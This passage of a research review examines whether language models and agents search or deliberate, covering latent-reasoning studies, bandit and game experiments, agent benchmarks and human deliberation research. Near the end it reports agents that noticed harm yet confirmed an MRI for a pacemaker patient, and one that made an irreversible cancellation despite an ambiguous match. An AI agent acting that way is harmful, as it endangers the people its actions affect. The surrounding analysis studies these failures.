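The same method gives a very different result when developers start from a pretrained language model. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the continuous thoughts and measured accuracy on versions of ProsQA.

| Model | With continuous thoughts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
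| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

In the pretrained GPT-2, the final answer already dominated at the first step and continued to dominate. The model had apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next point shared the hidden state with wrong neighbours, as superposition requires. Without its thoughts, the model scored 13.8%, far below the 50% that guessing between the two candidates would give. It was probably failing to answer in the normal way, so the drop overstates how much searching happened in the thoughts.

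Width also mattered more than depth. With about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer model scored 96.0%, while a narrow twelve-layer model scored 72.4%, and its score barely fell when its thoughts were removed. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining discourages superposition because it rewards a model for committing to one token in its last layers.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by stopping the hidden reasoning early. On logic puzzles, Coconut and a related method, CODI, rarely needed any continuous thoughts, whereas models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. Part of Coconut's original advantage came from training, since the no-reasoning models it outperformed had never seen the worked solutions. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer both with and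 without continuous thoughts, the two modes scored within half a percentage point on these puzzles.

On arithmetic problems, the continuous thoughts did help. The researchers could read a known correct solution from them in 65% to 93% of the correctly answered cases, depending on the model. This looks more like an ordinary chain of thought in compressed form than a parallel search. Another training method may come closer to parallel search. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports hidden states that combine several reasoning chains on mathematics problems. A model that does not need continuous thoughts may still have searched while it processed the question, and neither removal experiment would detect this.

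### Changes of mind in a looped model

Researchers can also watch an answer form in looped models. Huginn, an open model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before producing each token. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so researchers can stop it after any pass and decode the answer it would give.

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Jasmine Cui and Charles Ye gave the model Huginn 260 four-choice questions, each with the answers in 25 different orders, and decoded the probability of each answer after each of 30 passes. One question noted that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are classified as. Huginn first gave the answers roughly equal probabilities, then favored "fish", and then favored "echinoderm", the correct answer.

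Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three consecutive passes, and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final answer. They found backtracks in 32% of instances. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as measured by sentence embeddings. The new answer was correct in 52% of backtracks.

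They also report that accuracy was 34% higher in instances with a backtrack and conclude that revising made the model more accurate. The comparison does not establish this, because the instances without a backtrack may just have been harder. If 52% of the backtracking instances ended correctly, then about 39% of the others did, or 18% if the difference is in percentage points, so Huginn got most of the others wrong. The three wrong options also account for 100% of the abandoned answers, so either Huginn never abandoned a correct answer or the count left those cases out. If it left them out, the figures do not include the harm that backtracking did.

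To test whether difficulty mattered, Cui and Ye replaced the plausible wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones. They write in the abstract that this shortened exploration by 54%, but in the body of the paper, the original questions took 54% more passes than the easy ones, so the reduction was only about 35% (1 − 1/1.54). They counted exploration as over once the probabilities had nearly stopped changing for three passes, so a slow, steady rise towards one answer would also count as exploration.

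### Search or accumulation of evidence

Cui and Ye call the whole pattern a search. A simpler process could produce it too. Suppose the network adds up evidence for each answer k,

score(k) after pass i = score(k) after pass i − 1 + new evidence for k,

and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. In the starfish question, let the similarity of the words give "fish" 2 points on the first pass and nothing afterwards, while slower recall of biology gives "echinoderm" half a point on every pass. After two passes the scores are 2 and 1, and "fish" has a probability of 73% between the two. They draw level after four passes, and after six "echinoderm" has 73%.

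This is a backtrack by Cui and Ye's definition. The abandoned answer is the one most similar to the question, and replacing it with an unrelated option would remove the delay. But the process never works out the consequences of an option or returns to an earlier point. The options are given in the question, and the process evaluates them in the loose sense that the evidence determines the choice.

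Huginn's design gives some reason to prefer this explanation. Its loop starts from random noise and takes in the prompt again on every pass (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*). Equal probabilities at the start may therefore mean only that the network has not yet processed the question. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*) found that in many looped models each layer approaches a fixed point, where further passes leave its output unchanged. A state approaching a fixed point could pass close to a wrong answer on its way to the right one.

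Huginn's gradual pattern is also unusual. Olszowiec and colleagues found that six of eight looped models had fixed 76% to 89% of their answer tokens after one pass. Huginn had fixed only 33%, and took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%. In every model, the leading token switched about as often on harder competition problems as on easier ones, although Huginn's switched more often on arithmetic with longer numbers. These results weaken the claim that looped models in general deliberate longer on harder problems.

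Arithmetic tests for intermediate steps more directly. To work out 2 × 3 + 1, a model reasoning in order should arrive at 6 before 7. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this order in 67 problems that Huginn had solved, and found that the intermediate and final results both became prominent in the early passes, with no clear order. The two swapped ranks around the sixth pass in most examples, which might reflect some re-evaluation. More passes helped little on school mathematics problems. Accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.11% with 4 passes to 4.93% with 32, while written reasoning brought it to at least 24.87%. All these looped models are small, so the results may not carry over to GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune reported is also looped.

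Distinguishing search from accumulation would take different experiments. Researchers could begin with individual runs, because averaging 25 runs that each switch abruptly at different times produces a smooth curve. They would also need to look at raw scores rather than probabilities, because a rise in one probability forces the others down. If a model rejects "fish" and then looks for something else, the score for "fish" should sometimes fall before any other score rises, whereas in the accumulation example it never falls.

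A stronger test would use problems in which rejecting an option requires working out its consequences, such as a graph where the most obvious first link leads to a dead end. A model that searches should represent the points along that branch before it switches to another. The researchers could then alter the hidden state so that the dead end appears to continue to the goal. If the model now stayed on the branch, its original switch would have depended on finding the dead end.

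## Whether agents explore before they act in an environment

A model that answers a question can explore only by computing, in written text or in hidden states. An agent acts in an environment through tools or moves, so it can also explore by taking a step and observing the result. Running a failing program may settle in a second a question that pages of reasoning about the code would leave open. But some steps can't be undone, so exploring by acting can do damage that exploring in thought would avoid.

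### Exploring in thought and exploring by acting

In *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), an agent at each step can either write new reasoning before it acts or act directly. An agent that acts directly may still be using reasoning from earlier steps, because that reasoning is in its context.

How much an agent should think before acting depends on how serious a mistake would be. *CASEL* (2026) sorts steps into read, reversible, compensable and irreversible. In the invoice example, opening the invoice is a read, saving a draft reply is reversible and emailing the client is irreversible. Charging a card would be compensable, since a refund can make up for it.

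Thinking first helps only if the agent has the facts it needs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent trying to refund a charge, C2. The agent needs evidence that C2 is a duplicate, qualifies for a refund and has the right amount. If it has looked up only another charge, C1, the refund is unsupported even if it goes through. More reasoning would help here only if it led the agent to look up C2.

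### Greedy choices in bandit problems

The bandit problem isolates exploration through action. A player repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own unknown average, and tries to maximize the total reward. Pressing the button with the best record uses what the player already knows, while pressing another may earn less now but provides information for later choices.

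Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, give an example with five buttons and five presses so far. They compare language models with a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which in its usual form scores each button by

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button.

| Button | Rewards so far | Average | UCB score |
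|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.29 |
| Green | 0.3, 0.24 | 0.27 | 1.54 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.89 |
| Orange | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.29 |
| Yellow | None | Unknown | Infinite |

A greedy player presses red, but UCB presses yellow because it gives an untried button an infinite score. UCB also ranks blue above green, despite blue's lower average, because blue has been pressed once and green twice, so blue's true value is less certain.

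The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on 64 bandit problems, each with ten buttons and 50 presses. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without it, all three tried only 25%. The models did almost all of their exploring in the first ten presses, then kept to the best button they had found. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its record, even when that button gave low rewards.

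When the researchers had the models try every button at the start, the largest model performed almost as well as UCB. It could evidently use information about the buttons, but it did not gather enough on its own.

### Knowing the rule without following it

Schmied and colleagues then told the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its traces, but pressed that button in only 21% of those traces. In 58% of them (64% in the paper's introduction), it made the greedy choice, which was the highest-scoring button among those already tried. The two choices can differ only when the highest-scoring button is untried, so in these cases the model pressed a button it had already tried after calculating that an untried one scored higher.

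Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. The model clearly fails the third test, because its action contradicts the correct evaluation in its trace. But the model was applying a rule the researchers had given it, and its actions might match its evaluations more often when it makes them unprompted.

Other models fail at different points. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with three buttons. The model identified the right button in only 13.7% of steps and pressed it in 41.6% of those, compared with the 33% expected from pressing at random. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions did not follow from the reasoning before them. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) adds that measuring how much the gap reduces performance requires comparing the agent with an ideal player who has only the agent's information. Otherwise,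 part of the measured loss comes from things the agent could not have known.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. This raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12%, and an extra reward for untried buttons raised it from 50% to 70%. When trained without written reasoning, the model barely reached the level it had with reasoning before training. However, models trained to imitate UCB did about as well as UCB whether or not their examples contained reasoning. Written reasoning seems to have helped the model find a better strategy, but a model that had already learned one could follow it without writing out its reasoning.

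The smallest model also improved at tic-tac-toe. Its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0, a draw, against a strong search program. It needed a list of legal moves to play well. These results do not show whether it looked ahead, since Nagar and Tan's model improved without becoming a reliable searcher.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, before reasoning models became common, but some newer models still act greedily. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model played a game with two equally good buttons. At the least random settings, they switched buttons after a loss only 3% to 9% of the time. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested newer models on choosing from a grid of options after taking noisy measurements. It divides the gap between the chosen option and the best one into exploration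 loss, which comes from not measuring better options, and selection loss, which comes from choosing badly among those measured.

| Model | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.16 |

Even for GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, about 85% of the shortfall came from exploration. But the researchers ran every model with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The results therefore show that newer models can still explore too little when they act with little or no reasoning, but not how they would do with a long reasoning trace.

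### Little Alchemy 2

The buttons in a bandit task have no meaning, so players cannot use general knowledge to guess which are promising. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) used a video game in which such knowledge helps. Players of Little Alchemy 2 start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about 1.3%) produce anything.

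| Player | Elements found in up to 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI's reasoning model) | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average, and o1 had already surpassed people when the study appeared. The claim in the study's title therefore applies mainly to models without reasoning training.

The human average probably understates what people could find in 500 attempts, the number the models made, because the 29,493 players averaged about 159 attempts each and 90% stopped before 500. GPT-4o's shortfall may therefore be larger than it looks, and o1's lead smaller. The game is also public, so the models may have seen some of its recipes in training.

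Pan and colleagues examined two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has seldom used:

uncertainty = √(log T / (n + 1)),

where T is the number of attempts so far and n is how often the player has chosen the element. The other is empowerment, or how much an element would open up. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, while "alien" leads to one. For a pair of elements,

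empowerment = P(the pair works) × Σ P(the result is i) × empowerment of i.

People used both uncertainty and empowerment. Most of the models responded to uncertainty but hardly at all to empowerment, while o1 gave empowerment even more weight than people did. Making the models' sampling more random increased their use of uncertainty but not of empowerment. GPT-4o's total rose to 43 when it was prompted to reason step by step and look for useful elements, but the increase could be due to chance.

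To find out why, Pan and colleagues broke the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, into simpler units. They then looked for the units that best matched uncertainty, the eventual choice and empowerment. The best match for uncertainty was at layer 2, for the choice at layer 1 and for empowerment at layer 72. They suggest that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

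That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. All 80 layers run before the model produces a word, so layer 72 can still affect the choice. A unit in layer 1 might predict the choice only because the model tends to choose elements that appear rarely in the prompt, much as the prompt alone can make a tool call predictable. When the researchers switched off the empowerment unit, the model used empowerment even less, so the late-layer information must have had some influence. Switching off the uncertainty unit made most of the model's moves invalid, which suggests that the unit did more than represent uncertainty.

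In its visible reasoning for attempt 200, DeepSeek-R1 considers many pairs, ruling out some because they have already failed and others because they need elements it doesn't have. It then tries city and water to make a port, which fails. Ruling out pairs that have failed is a form of evaluation and may have affected the choice, though Pan and colleagues object that only the last sentence about the choice explains it. Researchers could test this by removing the record of a failure and seeing whether the model tries that pair again.

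### When reasoning replaces contact with the environment

In Little Alchemy 2, a model has to act once per turn however long it thinks. In software work, it can keep planning when it ought to run a test. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, call the choice between thinking through consequences and acting to observe them the "reasoning-action dilemma". They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback, and describe three forms:

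- Analysis paralysis: the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- Rogue actions: it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for the first result.
- Premature disengagement: it stops because it predicts success or failure, without checking.

"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated overthinking in 3,908 runs from 0 to 10, without seeing whether the fix had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs, but this does not show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models overthought more and may have failed for other reasons. An agent that gives up early also fails the task and gets a high overthinking score.

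Comparing runs by the same model is more informative. At low reasoning effort, o1 fixed 21.0% of the faults. When the researchers ran it twice at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, the rate rose to 27.3%, close to the 29.1% for a single high-effort run, which cost more. The score therefore identifies better runs, although the judge's scores may also have reflected other signs of poor work.

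At high effort, o1 wrote more reasoning than at low effort but scored slightly lower for overthinking (2.43 compared with 2.77), so longer reasoning was not the problem in itself. The paper calls the low-effort score 35% higher, but these averages give 14%. When the researchers let o1 call tools in its built-in format, its overthinking score fell to 1.05 and it fixed 47.7% of the faults. Much of its apparent preference for thinking over acting may have come from an awkward interface.

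These success rates are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents. More recent work also suggests that reasoning can help agents use feedback. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents with reasoning turned on moved much of their interpretation of tool results into the reasoning. How agents used additional effort varied widely by task.

More reasoning effort does not always make an agent consider doing nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist. The model left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that chance could explain. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and the paper concludes that agents need to be told that making no change is acceptable.

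### How often agents compare actions

Few studies directly count how often agents compare possible actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text environment of household tasks. They had another language model label 300 steps per condition by whether the agent had compared mutually exclusive actions.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for predicting its next observation, rewarded it for predicting an observation from a different step, or gave it rewards at random. The table covers agents that had a list of possible actions.

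| Reward in training | Steps comparing actions | Tasks solved per attempt | Steps with no executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 11.5% | 63.3% |
| True observation | 12.3% | 37.3% | 19.4% |
| Wrong observation | 9.7% | 34.6% | 14.3% |
| Random | 12.7% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

Without a list, the untrained model compared actions in 1.0% of steps, and the trained models did so in 2.0% to 8.3%. Every form of training made the model compare actions and succeed more often, but the model that compared most often was not the most successful. The trained models also wasted far fewer steps on actions that the environment could not carry out, which may explain much of their improvement. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since 12.7% of 300 steps is only 38.

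Most household steps, such as walking to the fridge, hardly require an agent to compare options. The averages don't show whether an agent compares them when a mistake would matter. Even when an agent does, it may act against what it has written. One agent wrote that a microwave would not heat its apple, considered the stove and then used the microwave anyway, which worked.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) gives stronger evidence that comparing options can help. It trained agents on puzzles with three or four boxes, some to imagine a single sequence of actions and others to imagine several branches. Both kinds solved about 30% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the single-sequence agents solved 41.0% and the branching agents 50.3%, in 400 attempts each. Both imagined about the same number of actions per attempt (22.2 and 21.6), so the branching agents' higher success rate did not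 come from imagining more actions.

Other researchers use external methods to compare an agent's possible actions. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) estimates the value of candidate tool calls before the agent makes one. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) runs different actions from the same saved state and uses the outcomes to train a controller that decides whether the agent should, for example, ask the user, search or make an irreversible change. Like Tree of Thoughts, these systems do not show that an agent would compare its options unaided. But running actions from a saved state lets researchers see what a rejected option would have led to, which they cannot learn from a trace alone.

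### Whether the next move is open when reasoning begins

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked how individual decisions formed. GPT-OSS 20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid, and the researchers forced it to answer at many points in its reasoning trace.

In the first tenth of the trace, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 for a random choice among four. By the last quarter, that probability had risen to 0.92. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. On the fourth test, these moves look quite different from the tool calls that probes could predict before any reasoning, probably because finding a route takes more work than recognising an unsuitable tool.

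The model usually changed its preferred move without correcting a factual mistake about its surroundings. The researchers asked it questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left, before and after 682 changes of preferred move. The correctness of its answers changed in only 14 cases. Some changes replaced a best move with a worse one. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall and still chose to walk into it.

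The text still strongly influenced the model's choices. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Because the added sentence named the answer and the model had to respond at once, this shows that the model follows a stated answer but doesn't show that it weighs the reasons for one.

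### Noticing a problem and acting anyway

An agent's failure to act on what it knows matters most when an action could cause harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, on tasks where the information showing that an action is harmful may appear on an earlier screen. For example, an agent might be about to confirm an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker.

Reasoning improved the agents' judgment of the tasks but did not reliably stop them from acting. When the researchers asked agents to judge the tasks, those using reasoning said to stop on 90–97% of the harmful ones and 9–15% of the harmless counterparts, compared with 62–73% and 38–44% for those without it. One DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict in 81–87% of its harmful runs at default effort. Qwen3.8-Max did so in 62% of its harmful runs and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%.

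Asking the agents whether to stop reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 points with reasoning. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the relevant fact was on the record in front of them. When they had read the fact several screens earlier, they said to stop in only 2–14% of harmful tasks. Comparing options just before acting may therefore fail because the agent does not recall what it already knows.

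Some agents take more care with irreversible steps. In one version of the tasks in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the step was reversible. But in another version, Qwen3.5-27B often made an irreversible cancellation when a second item also matched the request. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the second item in its final message, after the cancellation. Neither study reports how often agents compared acting with asking the user first, so they don't show whether making that comparison would reduce harm.

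## How people search through options, and how well they report it

Like language models, people don't examine every option, and they are often wrong about why they chose as they did. Researchers nonetheless often contrast human deliberation with the way models reason. Psychologists can't read people's thoughts directly, so they infer how people search from what they say, which moves they make and how long they take.

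### Thinking aloud

One of the oldest methods is to have people say whatever passes through their minds while they solve a problem. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including grandmasters, to do this while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. The grandmasters chose better moves, but their spoken analyses were not much deeper or broader than those of weaker but still skilled players. De Groot also noticed that players often returned to the same move several times and followed it a little further each time.

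Newell and Simon (1972) turned transcripts like these into something close to the trees that researchers now extract from reasoning traces. In one of their puzzles, the solver has to replace each letter with a digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. Newell and Simon divided the transcript into short phrases, worked out what the solver knew after each one, and drew a graph of the steps that showed where the solver went back to an earlier state.

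People who think aloud leave out whatever happens too quickly for them to notice. A chess player who dismisses thirty legal moves at a glance has nothing to report about them. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report thoughts they are already attending to without much changing how they solve the problem, although talking may slow them down. Asking people afterwards why they did something is less reliable, because they may have to infer the answer.

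A reasoning trace resembles a think-aloud transcript, but removing part of the trace can change the model's answer. Ericsson and Simon's argument implies that a person solving a puzzle would go through mostly the same steps whether or not they spoke their thoughts aloud.

### Inferring a search from moves

De Groot's result suggested that experts recognise good moves rather than search further for them. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary in a cognitive science journal, presents pattern recognition and look-ahead as the two sides of a continuing debate about expertise. The debate is difficult to settle using chess because researchers have struggled to build models that accurately predict an individual player's moves.

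van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used four-in-a-row instead, the game that Chen and colleagues later gave to language models. Their model of a human player scores positions with a heuristic and builds a tree a little at a time. Suppose it scores two moves, A and B, at 2.3 and 1.8. It looks further into A, which is ahead, and finds a reply that brings the score down to 0.3. A is now worth less than B, so the model turns to B. This is best-first search, which always extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides.

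To make the model err as people do, the researchers had it drop low-scoring branches, added random noise to the scores, and let it overlook some features of the board on each move. They fitted these tendencies separately to each of 40 people who played one another without a time limit. The model then predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting, while guessing would get about 6% right on a half-full board. After comparing 22 alternative models, the researchers concluded that predicting human moves required a heuristic, a tree search and a way of overlooking features.

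A different heuristic might have produced many of the same moves without any search, so the researchers also tested the model against data they had not used to fit it. The size of the model's search predicted how long people took, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares the model visited in its search matched where the players looked, with an average correlation of 0.54. Looking at a square doesn't prove that a player has imagined a move there, and a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation in response times unexplained. Still, there is no obvious reason why a model that only scored the current position would predict response times or where players looked.

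### Depth and practice

The model fit most players best with a planning depth of 4 to 6 plies. To see how depth changed with practice, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a ply per session, and they overlooked fewer features. They also played faster, so the extra depth did not come from taking longer over each move.

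The researchers measured playing strength by Elo rating, as in chess. The players gained about 90 points between the first and last sessions, equivalent to an expected score of about 63% against their earlier selves. In the fitted model, three changes account for the gain.

| Change between the first and fifth sessions | Effect on Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 ± 11 |
| Fewer oversights | +46 ± 12 |
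| Heuristic weights | −6.6 ± 3.5 |

Chen and colleagues contrast language models with people, whose expertise they say rests on deeper search. These figures suggest that noticing what is on the board matters at least as much as search depth. The two may be connected. Experienced players were also better at reconstructing the relevant features of a position from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who take in those features more sharply can evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead.

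The growth in depth also appeared outside the laboratory. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile version who had played at least 100 games, planning depth rose by a little under one ply between the first 20 games and games 81 to 100. But in another experiment, people with a 20-second limit planned about half a ply deeper than people with a 5-second limit, yet played no better. In the fitted model, more oversights at the longer limit cancelled out the benefit of the extra search.

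The estimate of 4 to 6 plies is less certain than the finding that depth increases with expertise. It contradicts what the players said about how far ahead they looked, and earlier studies found lower numbers. One reason for the uncertainty is that the main model ends its search at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people probably stop sooner. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. They could not determine the right threshold for that rule from the players' moves, but depth still increased with expertise across the range of thresholds they tried. They also note that the later moves in a plan are much vaguer than the first few.

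### People who have never played before

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people at the start of this process. They made 121 variants of games like tic-tac-toe, with different board sizes, numbers of opening moves and rules for winning. In the misère variants, the first player to complete a line loses. More than 1,000 people took part in the experiments.

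Their model, the "Intuitive Gamer", looks only one step ahead. It scores the position after each possible move by how far the move advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be chosen. To judge whether a game is fair, it plays a few complete games against itself this way and averages the results. Collins and colleagues call this "fast" because it uses few simulated games and "flat" because it hardly looks ahead within each one.

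In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of games they had never played and estimated the likely outcomes. The table shows the proportion of the variation in their average estimates that each model explained. Because people's answers contain noise, no model could be expected to explain more than about 0.82.

| Model of the player | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 |
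| Expert Gamer, searching about five plies deep | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in strong game programs | 0.60 |
| Intuitive Gamer without random choice | 0.53 |
| Random moves | 0.47 |

Another 302 people played 40 of the games, plus tic-tac-toe, once each. Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer typically assigned people's actual moves about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability of a random choice. It was the best of the three models for 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which most people already know, and some unusual games such as misère variants. Deeper versions of the model did about as well late in a game, when fewer moves are left and thinking ahead takes less effort.

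The comparison of moves does not isolate depth, because the Expert Gamer also has a more elaborate heuristic. But for estimates of the outcome, Collins and colleagues varied depth separately and found that deeper search fitted people less well. The games are also of a familiar kind, and people might look further ahead, or not at all, in a completely unfamiliar game.

A depth of one step seems far from 4 to 6 plies. Experience must explain some of the difference. The players in the five-session study had played about 100 practice games by the end, whereas Collins and colleagues' players had one attempt at each game. But van Opheusden and colleagues already estimated a depth of about five plies in the first session, and people are unlikely to have gone from one to five within about twenty games. The random stopping rule may account for part of the gap.

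The myopic rule that best fitted the language models' moves in four-in-a-row is close to how people choose the first time they play, and differs mainly from how they choose after practice. The experiment recorded people's moves but not their thoughts, so it is unknown whether beginners also imagine replies and then disregard them, as the language models seemed to.

### Branches and options that people never consider

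Even practised players examine only a small part of the tree of possible moves. Huys and colleagues (2012) studied how people decide what to leave out. Participants learned a small network of states in which each move brought a known gain or loss, then planned sequences of several moves to earn as much as possible. They tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as they reached a large loss, even if continuing would have led to a larger gain.

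Suppose one route gives −140, then +140, then +20, for a total of +20. Another gives −20, −20 and +20, for a total of −20. A complete search picks the first route. Someone who abandons any route that begins with a large loss never sees the gains that follow, and takes the second. Huys and colleagues found that people pruned this way even when it greatly lowered their totals, and that an ordinary dislike of losses did not fully explain it. They describe the pruning as a reflex. The best-first model of four-in-a-row also prunes, but it discards moves that score badly compared with the alternatives, which is usually a sensible use of limited time.

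In most everyday decisions, people have to think of the options themselves, rather than having them defined by rules as in a game, and only a few come to mind. Morris and colleagues (2021) found that which options come to mind depends largely on how good they have generally been in the past, while the choice among them depends more on how good each would be in the present situation.

A cook planning dinner for a guest who can't eat dairy may first think of pizza and lasagne, because the cook usually likes them, then think of a curry and pick it because it suits the guest. A dish that would suit the guest even better may never come to mind if the cook doesn't usually enjoy it. The cook can therefore compare the options carefully and still choose poorly. A short list of options is not evidence against deliberation, in people or in models, but it doesn't show why those options were considered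 and no others.

### Reasons that did not produce the choice

People can also be mistaken about the comparison itself. In a classic review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described studies in which people failed to report what had influenced them. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

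Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes such behaviour, not by observing the process that produced it. If so, outsiders with the same beliefs should give much the same explanations, and in several of the studies they did. An explanation that an outsider can reproduce provides little evidence of special access to the process. The same limitation applies to a probe that does no better than a predictor reading only the prompt.

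Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to justify choices they had not made. Participants saw pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons as readily as for their real choices, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

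Both results have limits. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softer may really have had that impression, and the pair's position may have influenced the choice by creating it. In that case, the report left out a cause but didn't invent one. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know much about the contents of their thoughts, such as what they are attending to or planning, and doubted only that people have access to the processes that produce those thoughts. Since the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, the study is also weak evidence of what they would have reported while thinking aloud.

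In the photograph experiment, people who missed the swap gave reasons for a choice they had never made, so those reasons cannot have produced it. This shows that people can invent convincing reasons without noticing, but it doesn't show that they do so for choices they really made. The stakes were also low, and people would presumably notice a swap in a more important choice, such as one between job offers.

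The stocking study resembles the experiments in which models follow a hint without mentioning it. People, like models, can leave out what influenced their choice, so an omission doesn't distinguish a reasoning trace from a human account. But this similarity doesn't make traces any more informative for a developer who relies on them to monitor a system.

### Reasoning length and human response time

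*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people by the amount of reasoning, not its content. It tests whether the problems on which a reasoning model writes most are also those on which people take longest. The study measured the model's effort in tokens because the time a model takes also depends on the hardware. The McGovern Institute at MIT, where Evelina Fedorenko's group did the work, describes the result as a similar "cost of thinking".

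*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises published findings that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces predicted human response times across seven reasoning tasks. Across problems within a task, trace length and response time had an average correlation of 0.57, so length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in response times between problems of the same kind. The correlation between the averages for whole tasks was 0.97, but this rests on only seven points, and a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.80 to nearly 1. Tasks with long descriptions also take people longer to read and give a model more to restate, which could raise the correlation between tasks.

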